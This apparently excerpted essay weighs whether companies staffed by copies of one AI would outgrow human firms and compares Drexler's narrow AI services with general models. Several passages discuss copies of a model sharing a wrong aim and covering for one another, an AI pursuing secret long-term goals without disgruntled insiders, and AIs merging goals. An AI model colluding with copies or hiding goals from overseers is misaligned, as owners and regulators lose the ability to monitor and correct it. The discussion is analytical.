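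The cells also have mostly the same reproductive interest, meaning that the same outcomes spread all their genes. A liver cell's descendants die with the body, so its genes reach the next generation only through egg or sperm cells, which carry copies of them. Selection over many generations therefore favours liver cells that help the body survive and reproduce.

Cancer is the exception. Mutations can make a cell divide when it should not, and its descendants then multiply and crowd out neighbouring cells. Selection favours these cells for a time, even though they usually die with the body. Bodies have defences, including DNA repair and immune cells that destroy some abnormal cells. So even a system whose parts begin with almost identical interests needs ways to detect the parts that change.

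Employees of a firm have no such common interest, which is why firms suffer from the principal-agent problem. A firm and a body may be equally modular, so we cannot tell from modularity alone whether the parts will work towards the same goal.

Copies of an AI all start from the same trained model, much as the cells of a body share a genome. If training has also given the copies the same aim, dividing their work into specialised roles would not make them check one another, just as the liver and heart do different work without acting as checks on each other. But a common origin does not guarantee a common aim. Identical twins share a genome and can still become rivals. Two copies of one model might negotiate for a buyer and a seller, each following different instructions. Changes in training or instructions could also turn some copies against the rest, which would be the closest equivalent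 of cancer.

### Patel's comparison with bacteria

Patel expects the gap between human firms and fully automated ones to resemble the gap between prokaryotes and eukaryotes. He says bacteria are simple and have barely changed in three billion years, whereas eukaryotes quickly became more complex and gave rise to organisms with trillions of cooperating cells. He thinks the key difference between the firms is that an AI firm could copy its workers and culture, and so evolve in a way that human firms cannot. He was only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

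In a footnote to his claim about bacteria, Patel acknowledges that the biologist Niko McCarty corrected him, but maintains that the general point stands because endosymbiosis changed how complex life could become. In endosymbiosis, one cell comes to live inside another. This process gave eukaryotes their mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy. The original claim was too strong, because bacteria have evolved a wide range of chemical abilities, including photosynthesis and antibiotic resistance, even though most have remained single cells.

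Patel also gives a physical reason for the difference. Bacteria produce energy at their surface. If a cell doubles in width and keeps its shape, its surface becomes four times as large and its volume eight times as large, so it has half as much energy per unit of volume. Mitochondria removed this limit by moving energy production inside the cell. Another reason he gives is that bacteria compete by reproducing quickly, and a longer genome takes longer to copy.

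The comparison supports the idea that a new kind of organisation can remove an old limit on size. It gives much less support to Patel's emphasis on copying, because bacteria already copy themselves quickly and accurately. On his own account, eukaryotes gained a better energy supply and room for a larger genome when two separate organisms merged. AI firms might still outgrow human firms because they can copy their workers, but the history of cells does not show that copying has this effect.

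### Biological causes that AI does not share

Some patterns in bodies have causes with no close equivalent in AI. An animal's energy use rises roughly with the three-quarters power of its mass, so an animal ten times as heavy uses only about 5.6 times as much energy. One prominent explanation is the geometry of the branching vessels that carry blood to every cell. There is no reason to expect data centres to follow this rule, since ten identical racks of computers use about ten times as much electricity as one.

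Heat also affects animals and computers differently. A mouse has far more skin per gram than an elephant, so for its weight it loses heat faster and must eat more to stay warm. A very large animal has trouble getting rid of heat. Computers also produce a lot of heat, but engineers can add cooling equipment or spread the machines over several buildings.

Evolution also cannot start from scratch, because every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce. In the giraffe, a nerve from the brain to the larynx runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up. The route was short in the giraffe's fishlike ancestors, and evolution lengthened it gradually as necks grew. An engineer would give the nerve a direct route. AI developers can discard a design and train a new model, or have AI copies translate a large program in 11 days, as happened with Bun. An organism's structure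 may therefore reflect its ancestry as much as any general requirement of large systems. Redesign has limits too, because even in the best layout a signal takes longer to travel further.

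## Why a company staffed by AI copies might outgrow human firms

Every firm in the historical record employed people. If those firms stopped growing because people have conflicting interests and know different things, a company staffed entirely by copies of one AI might grow larger. This is the main objection to Hanson's analogy. People who raise it can accept his whole account of business history and still deny that the same causes will apply to AI.

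### Workers with the same aims

The computer engineer Wei Dai argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than headcount. Many industries have economies of scale that would otherwise favour much larger companies. Dai mentioned familiar ones, such as spreading fixed costs, and also a gain from merging monopolies in different industries.

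Suppose one company makes all the engines in a country and another makes all the cars. An engine costs £20,000 to make, and the rest of the car costs nothing. If cars are priced at £80,000, customers buy 20,000 a year, and each £1,000 off the price sells another 1,000. If each company sets the price that earns it the most, this is the result:

Separate companies: engines at £60,000, cars at £80,000, 20,000 cars sold, joint profit £1.2 billion

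One merged company: engines at cost, cars at £60,000, 40,000 cars sold, profit £1.6 billion

The separate companies each add a profit margin, and the engine maker ignores the car sales that its high price prevents. The merged company earns £400 million more and its customers pay £20,000 less per car. Human companies can merge too, but coordinating more people may cost them more than the £400 million they gain.

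Dai imagined a company in which every worker is an AGI that tries to do what the chief executive wants. Such a company would avoid almost all the costs that arise when workers have different aims. A human shop manager who wants a bigger budget may exaggerate the cost of repairs, so head office pays auditors to check his figures. Copies with the same aim could ask each other and get an honest answer. Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not run the entire economy if efficiency were all that mattered. Ownership and control would then be as centralised as possible, though each copy might still do only one kind of work.

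Dai later recalled that Carl Shulman had made a similar argument about computer emulations of human brains. A company of emulations would have to either fill every post with copies of one loyal person or pick the best person for each post and accept that their values differ. Dai thought copies of an AGI could probably specialise without losing their common aim, so a company of AGIs could grow larger.

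Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes how such a company might run. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has to rely on summaries and filtered reports because he can't directly oversee 200,000 employees. Patel imagines replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI Pichai, who could review every code change and handle every negotiation. A central version would absorb what the copies learned. Patel thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for this central version, because a single strategic decision can be worth billions.

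Patel expects these copies to want what the company wants and to understand it better than human staff do. A large organisation needs both, but Dai's argument supports only the first.

### What is lost between tiers

People who want the same thing still misunderstand one another. *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, by the economist Oliver Williamson (1967), used this to explain why firms stop growing. It cited experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, which are described in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015). Bartlett had people pass stories along a chain, and names, numbers and even conclusions changed within a few retellings. In one case, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each working from the previous drawing, and the last version was recognisably a cat.

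In Williamson's model, each manager can supervise only a limited number of people, so a larger firm needs more tiers. Each time instructions pass from one tier to the next, only a fraction of the superior's intentions gets through, and the losses multiply. This is how much remains after five steps:

If each step preserves 90%: 0.90⁵ ≈ 59%

If each step preserves 99%: 0.99⁵ ≈ 95%

The same problem affects information travelling up the firm. The person at the top also has limited time, so to learn about a new division she has to learn less about the old ones.

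The table applies the model to an imaginary company where each manager supervises ten people. A front-line worker who carries out the owner's intentions perfectly brings in £100,000 a year. Each worker costs £60,000, including a share of the managers' pay.

| Front-line workers | Steps from the top | Intentions that arrive (90% per step) | Yearly profit (90% per step) | Intentions that arrive (99% per step) | Yearly profit (99% per step) |
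|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 73% | £13 million | 97% | £37 million |
| 10,000 | 4 | 66% | £56 million | 96% | £361 million |
| 100,000 | 5 | 59% | −£95 million | 95% | £3.5 billion |

At 90%, the owner should stop at 10,000 workers, because another tier would multiply the wage bill by ten but useful output by only nine. At 99%, she could keep adding tiers until the company had far more workers than there are people on Earth. A fairly small improvement in communication therefore raises the limit so far that something else would stop the company first. For example, Williamson assumed a fixed price for the product, but a company that sold so much would have to cut its prices.

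Loyal copies would not automatically get from 90% to 99%. Williamson wrote that control loss would occur even if subordinates fully shared their superiors' objectives. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expressed a similar reservation when summarising Dai's post for his newsletter. In his experience of large companies, the trouble was that the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily, not that his aims differed from the company's. Explaining the whole plan to every worker might take too much effort even if all of them were perfectly loyal.

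A company staffed by AI copies can send the owner's exact words to every copy at once, so no copy has to rely on a manager's retelling. If an AI manager could supervise a hundred workers instead of ten, 10,000 workers would be two steps from the top instead of four. If each step still passed on 90% of the owner's intentions, 81% would reach the workers instead of 66%. But exact words can still be ambiguous, and if the plan is too long for a copy to use well, someone has to summarise it.

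Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, because a badly informed manager asks worse questions and so gets worse answers. They simulated one manager and one perfectly honest subordinate. In an early version, where the quality of answers was proportional to the quality of questions, control rose and fell but did not collapse. It collapsed only after they assumed that answers deteriorate faster than questions. They based that assumption on experiments with human memory, so the simulation is weak evidence that a company of AI copies would break down.

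By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicting aims harm companies much more than the problems he had raised. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had once told him that even people with identical values can coordinate badly. Dai asked what other factors Hanson had in mind and got no answer.

### Whether the copies are loyal

The argument assumes that developers can make the copies reliably pursue their owner's aims. Shah found the argument "quite compelling" on that assumption. If the assumption is false, the copies might agree with each other but not with the owner. If training gives a model a slightly wrong aim, every copy has it. A dishonest manager in a human firm has to worry that a colleague will report him, but copies with the same wrong aim would have no reason to report each other.

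One commenter pointed out that Bostrom had anticipated much of Dai's argument in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom also argued that perfectly loyal parts would help an AI system pursue secret long-term goals, because it would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe. Regulators and journalists also learn about companies from disgruntled employees, so a company without them would be harder for outsiders to watch as well as cheaper to run.

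Patel expects the principal-agent problem to disappear among the workers but to get worse between the AI managers and the shareholders. The managers would know everything about the company, while the shareholders would know no more than they do now. In a human company, the shareholders may at least hear from a finance director who disagrees with the chief executive. If copies of one model hold both posts, a second opinion is worth much less. Shareholders could hire a different company's AI to check the managers, but they would then be paying for monitoring again, and the savings on monitoring were supposed to let the company grow.

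### Copying a company and testing its plans

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, asks why excellent companies do not clone themselves and take over every industry. Evolution requires things that vary, face selection and replicate. Companies vary widely in efficiency, and bad ones go bankrupt, but a good company can't replicate. It has to staff a new division with different people, and the division may have none of the qualities that made the parent successful.

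A company of AI copies could grow by copying its workers, since each copy would start with all the skills of the original. Patel adds that it could copy whole teams that are known to work well together. Retail chains already grow by repeating a shop that works, and they are the firms that raised their share of employees during the last century. An AI company might grow the same way in work that is much harder to standardise than running a shop.

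Copying also spreads mistakes, so the company needs some way to discover which of its plans are bad. Branwen distinguishes fast internal planning from the slow external test of profit and bankruptcy. Bankruptcy shows that a company has failed, but not which of its billions of decisions were wrong. Internal measures, however, can mislead in ways that bankruptcy does not. A company that promotes managers for high customer ratings may end up with excellent ratings and no profit. Patel sees this as a reason one giant firm is not inevitable, because a company that grows too large risks planning for a market that no longer resembles the real one.

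Dai and Shah disagreed about whether a company could run such a test internally. Dai suggested running each division like a separate company, with a chief executive who steps in only when coordination would clearly help. Shah objected that the divisions would no longer compete with other firms and would succeed or fail together. Dai replied that the company could keep separate accounts and close any division that lost money. Shah accepted this but said he had been imagining each division as the only supplier in its field, in which case the company would have nothing to replace a closed division with.

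Separate accounts are also only as good as the prices in them. If the company makes all the world's steel, someone in the company chooses the price its car division pays for steel, and the division's profit depends partly on that choice. The economist Ludwig von Mises made a similar objection to socialism in 1920. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) summarises his argument that factories and machines have no genuine market prices if nobody owns them privately, so a planner can't tell which uses of them are efficient. A company with half of an industry can still compare its costs with its competitors'. This comparison becomes less informative as the company buys up those competitors, which gives even a very efficient AI company a reason to leave some of them independent.

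### One AI for a whole country

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai also thought some governments would foresee these gains, nationalise all productive resources and put them under one AGI, perhaps one loyal to a supreme leader or a small group. Other countries would then have to do the same or fall behind.

Shah thought this was a more serious danger than a giant company, since antitrust law already restrains companies and he saw no strong reason to expect that to stop. But he doubted that competition would force countries to copy each other, because an inefficient country usually survives, while an inefficient company goes bankrupt. Dai admitted that he had oversimplified, and named other pressures, including domestic politics and the desire for prestige and military power. Shah agreed that direct military competition would push countries in this direction.

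Dai's example was the Soviet Union. When its planned economy seemed likely to outperform the West, many Westerners supported central planning. He acknowledged that this was also a cautionary tale about predicting the future from theory, as he was doing. A government that owned the whole economy would have no domestic competitors to compare itself with, so it might take a long time to find out that its AI was planning badly.

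### Knowledge that head office cannot gather

The Soviet example belongs to an older debate among economists. In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Friedrich Hayek replied in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that nobody could have that information. One person knows that a ship is about to sail half empty, and another knows of spare stock that could cover a shortage. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words, and some is useful for only a few hours. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions.

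If Hayek was right, a company of perfectly loyal workers would still have trouble growing. His argument therefore defends Hanson's analogy better than the principal-agent problem does, provided that AI can't gather the knowledge either.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI increasingly turns local knowledge into data that can be sent to head office. A shopkeeper used to know which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but a retailer's head office can now learn this from its sales records. By learning from records of experts at work, AI systems can also pick up skills that the experts find hard to explain. AI then helps head office process far more data than a human manager could read.

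Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. No contract can specify everything a manager should do, so how hard she works depends on what she expects to gain. If she owns her ovens, learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat will benefit her even if she later falls out with headquarters. If headquarters owns the ovens, she can't use them after a quarrel, so she has less reason to learn. But headquarters can then run the two cafés together, which may make her effort more valuable.

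The model measures these two effects with two numbers:

- λ (lambda) is the coordination multiplier, which is 1 or more. If it is 1.5, a manager's extra effort is worth one and a half times as much when headquarters directs both cafés' assets together.
- α (alpha) is local autonomy, which is between 0 and 1. If it is 0.2, a manager working alone could get a fifth of the value that her extra effort would have if she worked with headquarters and her own café's assets.

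Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the gains with a standard formula, the Shapley value. It treats the three parties as joining the business in random order, and each receives what it adds on arrival. There are six possible orders. The manager arrives before headquarters in three of them and has to work alone. In one, she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining two she arrives last, and her incentive is then the same whoever owns the cafés. If her extra effort is worth 1 when she works with headquarters and her own café's assets, the other four orders give her these incentives:

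Manager owns her café: 3/6 × α + 1/6 × 1

Headquarters owns both cafés: 3/6 × 0 + 1/6 × λ

Multiplying both by six shows that she has the stronger incentive under headquarters' ownership if:

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters' own incentive is never weaker when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more efficient. If α is 0.2, the condition holds when λ is above 1.6. Central ownership may still be more efficient when λ is lower, because the condition isn't necessary.

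All this assumes that the manager's knowledge can be transferred. If it can't, headquarters gains nothing from owning an oven that only she knows how to use profitably, and local ownership does better in the model, as Hayek would have expected.

For a larger company, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add N, the number of local units, and K, the number of units whose information headquarters can process. If the units are alike, central ownership is more efficient when:

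λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Take ten units with α at 0.2. If headquarters can process five of them, the threshold is:

(10/5) × (1 + 0.2 × 11/9) ≈ 2.49

If AI allows headquarters to process all ten:

(10/10) × (1 + 0.2 × 11/9) ≈ 1.24

With a coordination multiplier of 1.5, the company would meet the condition only after headquarters had gained the extra capacity. But if the company then grew to twenty units and K stayed at ten, the threshold would rise to about 2.44, almost its original value. In this model, AI therefore removes the limit on size only if headquarters' capacity keeps up with the company's growth. The local units may also use AI to do more complicated things, which would give headquarters more to process.

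Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's result depends on strong simplifications, such as the assumption that coordination multiplies the value of effort by the same amount whether headquarters coordinates two units or two hundred. They do not estimate λ or α for any real industry, so the model explains how AI could favour central ownership but does not predict how often it will.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list cases in which local decision-making should survive. AI systems may do badly in rare situations for which they have little data. A rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth, and a trading program placed next to a stock exchange can react before a distant headquarters could. Laws may require a human to make certain decisions. They expect such cases to become a smaller share of the economy as AI improves.

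### What retail chains have already centralised

Some retail chains have used software to help headquarters make decisions for their shops. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built a computer system at headquarters that forecast customer numbers and told each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the shop manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make one. In 1987, Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite. It later added a system that automatically generated orders for each shop, and managers at headquarters decided what the shops would stock.

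Large chains also took business from small shops over the same period. According to studies that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite, single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Other research found that companies that invested more in information technology grew larger, mainly in sales rather than staff, which fits the stable concentration of employment over the last century.

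The examples of Mrs. Fields and Walmart are good evidence that better information can move decisions from shops to head office, which is a change in control within a company. The growth of the four largest retailers is a change in ownership, and information technology is only one possible cause. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe how private equity funds have bought and combined many small businesses, which a fund might do without improving how the businesses are run.

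This history can't show what advanced AI will do. Mrs. Fields and Walmart used forecasting software and databases, but people still managed the shops and the headquarters. Shops are also unusually easy to run from a distance, because they resemble each other and record every sale. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that past trends may not continue as AI becomes more powerful. They propose testing whether companies that adopt AI then give their local managers less authority, which would be much more direct evidence.

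### Knowledge that moves outward

The economist Avi Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, that if AI can carry a café manager's knowledge to headquarters, it can also carry knowledge the other way. He notes that franchise companies already put many local procedures in a manual, while the knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how to market a brand or manage suppliers, is often at headquarters. With advanced AI, an independent restaurant owner could forecast demand and plan her stock as well as a chain does, so she would have less reason to join one.

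Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that the logic can run this way, but they expect central ownership to win where coordination matters a lot and local managers can do little alone. Goldfarb's reply suggests that AI will change how much they can do alone. Suppose AI raises headquarters' capacity from five units to ten, as before, but also raises α from 0.2 to 0.6. The threshold is now:

(10/10) × (1 + 0.6 × 11/9) ≈ 1.73

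A company with a multiplier of 1.5 would no longer meet the condition. The model holds α fixed while K rises, so it leaves out the effect that Goldfarb thinks most important.

There is some early evidence that AI strengthens individuals. Goldfarb cites a 2025 field experiment on product development in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. He also points to platforms such as Shopify, which gives millions of small sellers payment and logistics tools that once required a large company. The sellers own their businesses and make their own decisions, but they depend on a company that sets the platform's rules, so control over their businesses is still partly centralised.

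Goldfarb's argument requires most people to have access to advanced AI. He thinks this is likely, because personal computers and the internet spread widely and generative AI has spread faster. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. But small firms could use AI every day and still fall behind if a developer kept its most capable model for itself, or if only large companies could pay for enough computing power.

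OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has predicted that one-person companies will be worth a billion dollars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this as a sign that AI will strengthen the trend towards concentration, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally mean radical decentralisation. The outcome depends on how many such companies there are. If ten thousand of them competed, ownership would be dispersed, even though one person in each would control work that many people used to do.

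### Contracts that become cheaper too

AI could also make it easier to buy from other companies. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, predict that in some industries this will split large firms into many small specialists. They have a commercial interest in that future, which they disclose in the paper, because both founded Mantix, a company that builds infrastructure for business AI agents.

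The argument begins with the cost of connecting suppliers' systems. If 40 suppliers each need a custom connection to every other, they need 780 connections. With one shared protocol, a set of rules for exchanging requests and results, they need only 40. AI agents can also write and repair the connecting software, and often work out what another system's data means when its labels differ from their own system's. A company could then assemble a service from outside specialists instead of employing its own.

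Somebody still has to check the results. In Klein and Wieczorek's model, the cost of checking a task that involves k suppliers is:

b × k^γ + d × q × k²

Here b and d are constants. The first term is the cost of checking each supplier's work separately, and γ is below 1 if the same tests can be reused. The second term is the cost of making sure that the suppliers' results agree with each other, where q is the fraction of suppliers whose results have to agree. Suppose b and d are 1 and γ is 0.5:

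| Suppliers per task | Cost if no results have to agree (q = 0) | Cost if a quarter do (q = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 16 | 4 | 68 |

Quadrupling the number of suppliers doubles the cost of checking if their results are independent, but raises it more than elevenfold if a quarter of them have to agree. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect small specialists to do well in research, analysis and marketing, where a client can review each piece of work separately, but not in bank settlement, where every record has to match. They also think specialists have an advantage in fast-changing fields, because they can spread the cost of keeping up across many clients.

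Even where firms split up, ownership might become more concentrated elsewhere. Klein and Wieczorek warn that the suppliers of AI models and cloud computing could become very large, and that whoever owns the shared protocol could use it to control access. Their evidence so far is mostly anecdotes about how easily developers can connect new tools, and they leave proper tests to future work.

Klein and Wieczorek also recognise that AI can make large firms easier to manage, which by itself would favour growth. Coase's theory allows for both effects, because a firm stops growing where internal and market costs are equal. Suppose each is £10 for some task:

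AI cuts the internal cost to £4 and the market cost to £6: the firm takes on the task and grows.

AI cuts the internal cost to £4 and the market cost to £2: the firm buys the service from outside and shrinks.

The internal cost falls by the same amount in both cases. Coase's theory therefore predicts larger firms only if AI reduces internal costs more than market costs. Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, wrote that this reasoning began as a tautology. We can't use the theory to predict whether firms will grow or shrink until someone measures both costs.

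Many of the expected savings would help firms and markets alike. An AI that can read a million pages of internal reports can read as many pages of suppliers' contracts, and a protocol that connects two departments can also connect two companies. Loyalty favours firms, because two copies that serve the same owner have no reason to deceive each other, whereas a buyer's AI and a seller's AI still disagree about the price. Dai's argument is therefore a better reason to expect larger firms than the general claim that AI will improve communication.

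Even this advantage might not last. Dai had argued earlier that AGIs with different aims could coordinate far more easily than people can, for example by merging their goals into one set that they all pursue. If AIs working for different owners could make such agreements and trust each other to keep them, a company would no longer need to own its suppliers to rely on them. Ownership could then stay dispersed, but control would still be centralised, because the AIs that had merged their goals would act as one decision-maker.

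## Narrow AI services and general-purpose models

One forecast about AI itself, drawn partly from experience with software, is now old enough to compare with events, unlike the forecasts about companies staffed by AI copies, which nobody can test yet. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the report that prompted Hanson's post, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI would consist of many services with bounded tasks. A month later, OpenAI published GPT-2, an early large language model. Within a few years, leading AI companies were selling single models that could translate, write code and answer medical questions.

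### A service for each task

Researchers who worried about superintelligence usually imagined one agent that learned, improved itself and pursued its own goals. Drexler started instead from what AI developers were already doing. He defined a service as a task that a system performs for a client with limited resources and time. For example, a translation service translates a sentence and stops. It may need broad knowledge, including some chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook well, but its task is still narrow. The client may be a person or another program, and Drexler expected large services to call on many smaller ones.

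He expected services as different as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design to be "substantially distinct computational systems", partly because he thought the software engineering practice of dividing large systems into modules would remain useful however capable AI became.

To cover every task, such a collection has to be able to grow, so Drexler included services that develop other services. If a hospital wanted AI to read a new type of scan, development services would collect examples, train a model and test it. The finished model would not need to be able to train other models.

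Drexler separates learning a task from performing it. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for what he can already do. Human brains combine the two abilities, but AI developers usually train a system first and then release a fixed version. Drexler uses self-driving cars to explain why this is efficient. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour, their developer can train one new version on 100,000 hours of experience and send it to every car.

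The separation also had a safety purpose. AI would still speed up AI research, but no single system would need to rewrite itself. Peter McCluskey, in *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), described this as taking the "self-" out of recursive self-improvement.

It is debatable how much of this was a prediction. Drexler (2019) called his approach "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides. The report's claim is only that developers will build distinct services or readily could, which may be true even if they build something else. His definition of a service is also wide enough to include a general-purpose agent, as long as the agent works for a client.

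The report's more specific claims are easier to test. Drexler saw no compelling advantage in training one undifferentiated system on a comprehensive range of very different tasks, and he found it hard to imagine what it "could even mean" for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge.

### Programs that buy and sell

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson traced Drexler's idea to work that Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller published in 1988. They proposed organising computation as a market, an approach they called "agoric" after the Greek word for marketplace. A program would consist of many small modules, each with its own resources and property rights. Each module would pay for the memory and processor time it used and charge other modules for its work.

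Suppose two modules can sort a list, and one charges 2 units while the other charges 3 because it uses more processor time. Other modules will buy from the cheaper one, so whoever wrote the expensive one has a reason to improve it. If many modules suddenly request processor time, its price rises and the less urgent jobs wait. No central program has to track how urgent every job is, the advantage Hayek saw in markets among people. Miller and Drexler expected a large market of this kind to become more intelligent through the interactions of programs and people. Drexler later made a similar claim in a report, that a pool of services can be generally intelligent even if none of its members is.

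The 1988 market would have divided the system internally and also dispersed ownership and control, because each module's owner could set a price or refuse a sale. The 2019 report doesn't require that dispersal. One company could own and direct every service, and Drexler accepted that automated AI research is compatible with either strong or weak centralisation.

### The objections in 2019

Rohin Shah, whom Hanson quoted in the post, thought the lesson from deep learning was different from that of conventional software. Developers got better results when they trained one network "end to end", from raw input to final output, than when they designed the steps in between. Older speech-recognition systems, for example, turned sound into basic speech sounds, then into words, then into sentences. If the first stage discarded a pause that would have helped separate two words, the later stages could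 not recover it. A network that learns the whole task can learn to keep the pause.

Shah said end-to-end training had already won in computer vision and language, and seemed to be winning in robotics. He agreed with Drexler that services would come first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a single general system to outperform the services at most tasks once someone could build it.

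Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that many tasks are hard to divide. His example was writing the critique itself, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He also thought services needing similar abilities would merge. A legal service and a medical service both have to read carefully and notice contradictions, so it may be wasteful to develop those abilities twice.

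Ngo objected to modular AI only if people had to specify or even understand the modules, because he expected modules that a system learned for itself to work much better. He pointed out that if any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one.

McCluskey thought modularity mattered less in machine learning than in ordinary programming, though he expected it to be valuable where developers combine the two. As a test, he proposed that a self-driving car should contain more than ten separately trained machine-learning modules if Drexler was right, and fewer if not. He searched briefly and found no clear answer. In 2024, Tesla told customers that it had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets with a single end-to-end network. This supports Shah's view, but it is one company's description of its own product.

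Hanson replied that people were concluding too much from newer machine-learning systems having less visible structure than the systems they replaced. Particular kinds of system had often become more or less integrated in the past, but this hadn't revealed a general trend. He still expected larger systems to need much more structure. He noted that the critics agreed with Drexler that people can inspect and control the interfaces between services more easily than the insides, but disagreed with him about whether efficiency would make the services themselves very large.

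Both sides could be partly right, because one model might perform thousands of tasks, as Shah and Ngo expected, and still have a lot of internal structure.

### Why one model can perform many tasks

Shah and Ngo came much closer than Drexler to being right about scope. Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Representing "bank" as the edge of a river rather than a business helps the model predict "boat" after "She rowed to the bank and tied up her". The same representation helps it translate the sentence into German, which has different words for the two kinds of bank, and answer a question about where she went. Separate models for these tasks would each have to learn this distinction and many others.

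Developers can then adapt the pretrained model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Often they only have to describe the task in the prompt.

This also saves money, because all the tasks share the cost of pretraining. Suppose it costs £20 million to train a good model from scratch for one task. Pretraining a general model costs £100 million, and adapting it costs £100,000 per task:

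6 tasks, separate models: 6 × £20m = £120m

6 tasks, one general model: £100m + 6 × £0.1m = £100.6m

1,000 tasks, separate models: 1,000 × £20m = £20bn

1,000 tasks, one general model: £100m + 1,000 × £0.1m = £200m

The general model is slightly cheaper for six tasks and a hundred times cheaper for a thousand. Drexler had made a similar argument about cars, where the training cost per car falls as more cars share the training. He applied it to many copies that do similar work. Pretraining also spreads the cost over different kinds of work, and Drexler underestimated in his report how much this would matter. This was partly understandable, since fine-tuning had become popular for language models only months before. He has since acknowledged that one general technology now provides services he had expected from specialised systems.

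Pretraining also makes progress lumpier than Hanson expected, because one expensive training run can improve many services at once. Still, general ability has grown with each generation of models rather than arriving in a single jump.

Drexler's separation of learning from performing has lasted better. Companies still train a model and then release a version with fixed parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. But a general model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. What it learns this way is lost when the conversation ends, unless the product saves it in an external memory. Shah worried about systems that keep learning or planning while they work, and mentioned external memory as one way this could happen. In Drexler's scheme, a new task calls for a development service, whereas a general model can often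 start on it immediately.

### Where specialised models keep an advantage

A general model is usually larger than a specialised one, so each use costs more. Suppose a request costs 1p with a general model and 0.1p with a small specialised one that costs £90,000 to develop. A company that uses the small model saves 0.9p per request, so it recovers the development cost after 10 million requests. A small model makes sense for a shop that sorts millions of customer messages a month, but not for a lawyer who needs an unusual clause once.

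Small models can also be more accurate than general-purpose ones on a narrow task. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues asked a large language model to explain its answers to training questions, then trained a smaller model on both the answers and the explanations. The smaller model, with 770 million parameters, beat a general model with 540 billion on a test of whether one statement follows from another.

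The comparison favoured the small model in one respect, because it had trained on many examples of the task, while the general model was given only a few in its prompt. The small model also depended on general models. Its developers had started from a pretrained model and trained it on explanations generated by a larger one. So specialised services can survive, but many of them will run on cheaper models derived from a general one.

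Specialisation by hand has been less durable. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a system that engineers had adapted for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The system used hand-designed strategies to choose which of its many candidate programs to submit, and finished in the 49th percentile. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, which reached the gold-medal standard under the contest's limits without those strategies. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation, because o3 was also a better model. But it fits Shah's view that human-designed structure can help for a time and then become unnecessary.

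Some specialised systems learn from data unlike ordinary text. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learns mainly from biological sequences and known protein structures. A language model's knowledge of grammar is little help with that task, so there is less to gain from using one model for both.

### Experts inside one network

Language models can now do a much wider range of tasks, but the number of parts designed by people has not grown to match. Most models are stacks of layers with the same basic design. Developers extended what they could do largely by adding parameters and data, rather than building separate parts for tasks such as translation and arithmetic. This counts against Hanson's forecast if he meant designed structure, but training can also produce structure that nobody planned.

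Drexler used a 2017 translation system by Noam Shazeer and colleagues as an example. It contained thousands of small networks, called experts, and a gate that selected several of them for each fragment of text. This design, called a mixture of experts, lets a model have far more parameters without using all of them on every word. Drexler put the increase in capacity at a thousandfold. The experts all started with the same design but learned to handle different features of grammar and meaning during training.

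If the gate chooses experts 3 and 7 for a fragment and gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the result is:

Output = 0.7 × E₃(x) + 0.3 × E₇(x)

Here x is the list of numbers representing the fragment, and E₃(x) and E₇(x) are the lists the two experts return. If the model's final prediction is wrong, training adjusts both experts and the gate together, so how each expert develops depends on the others.

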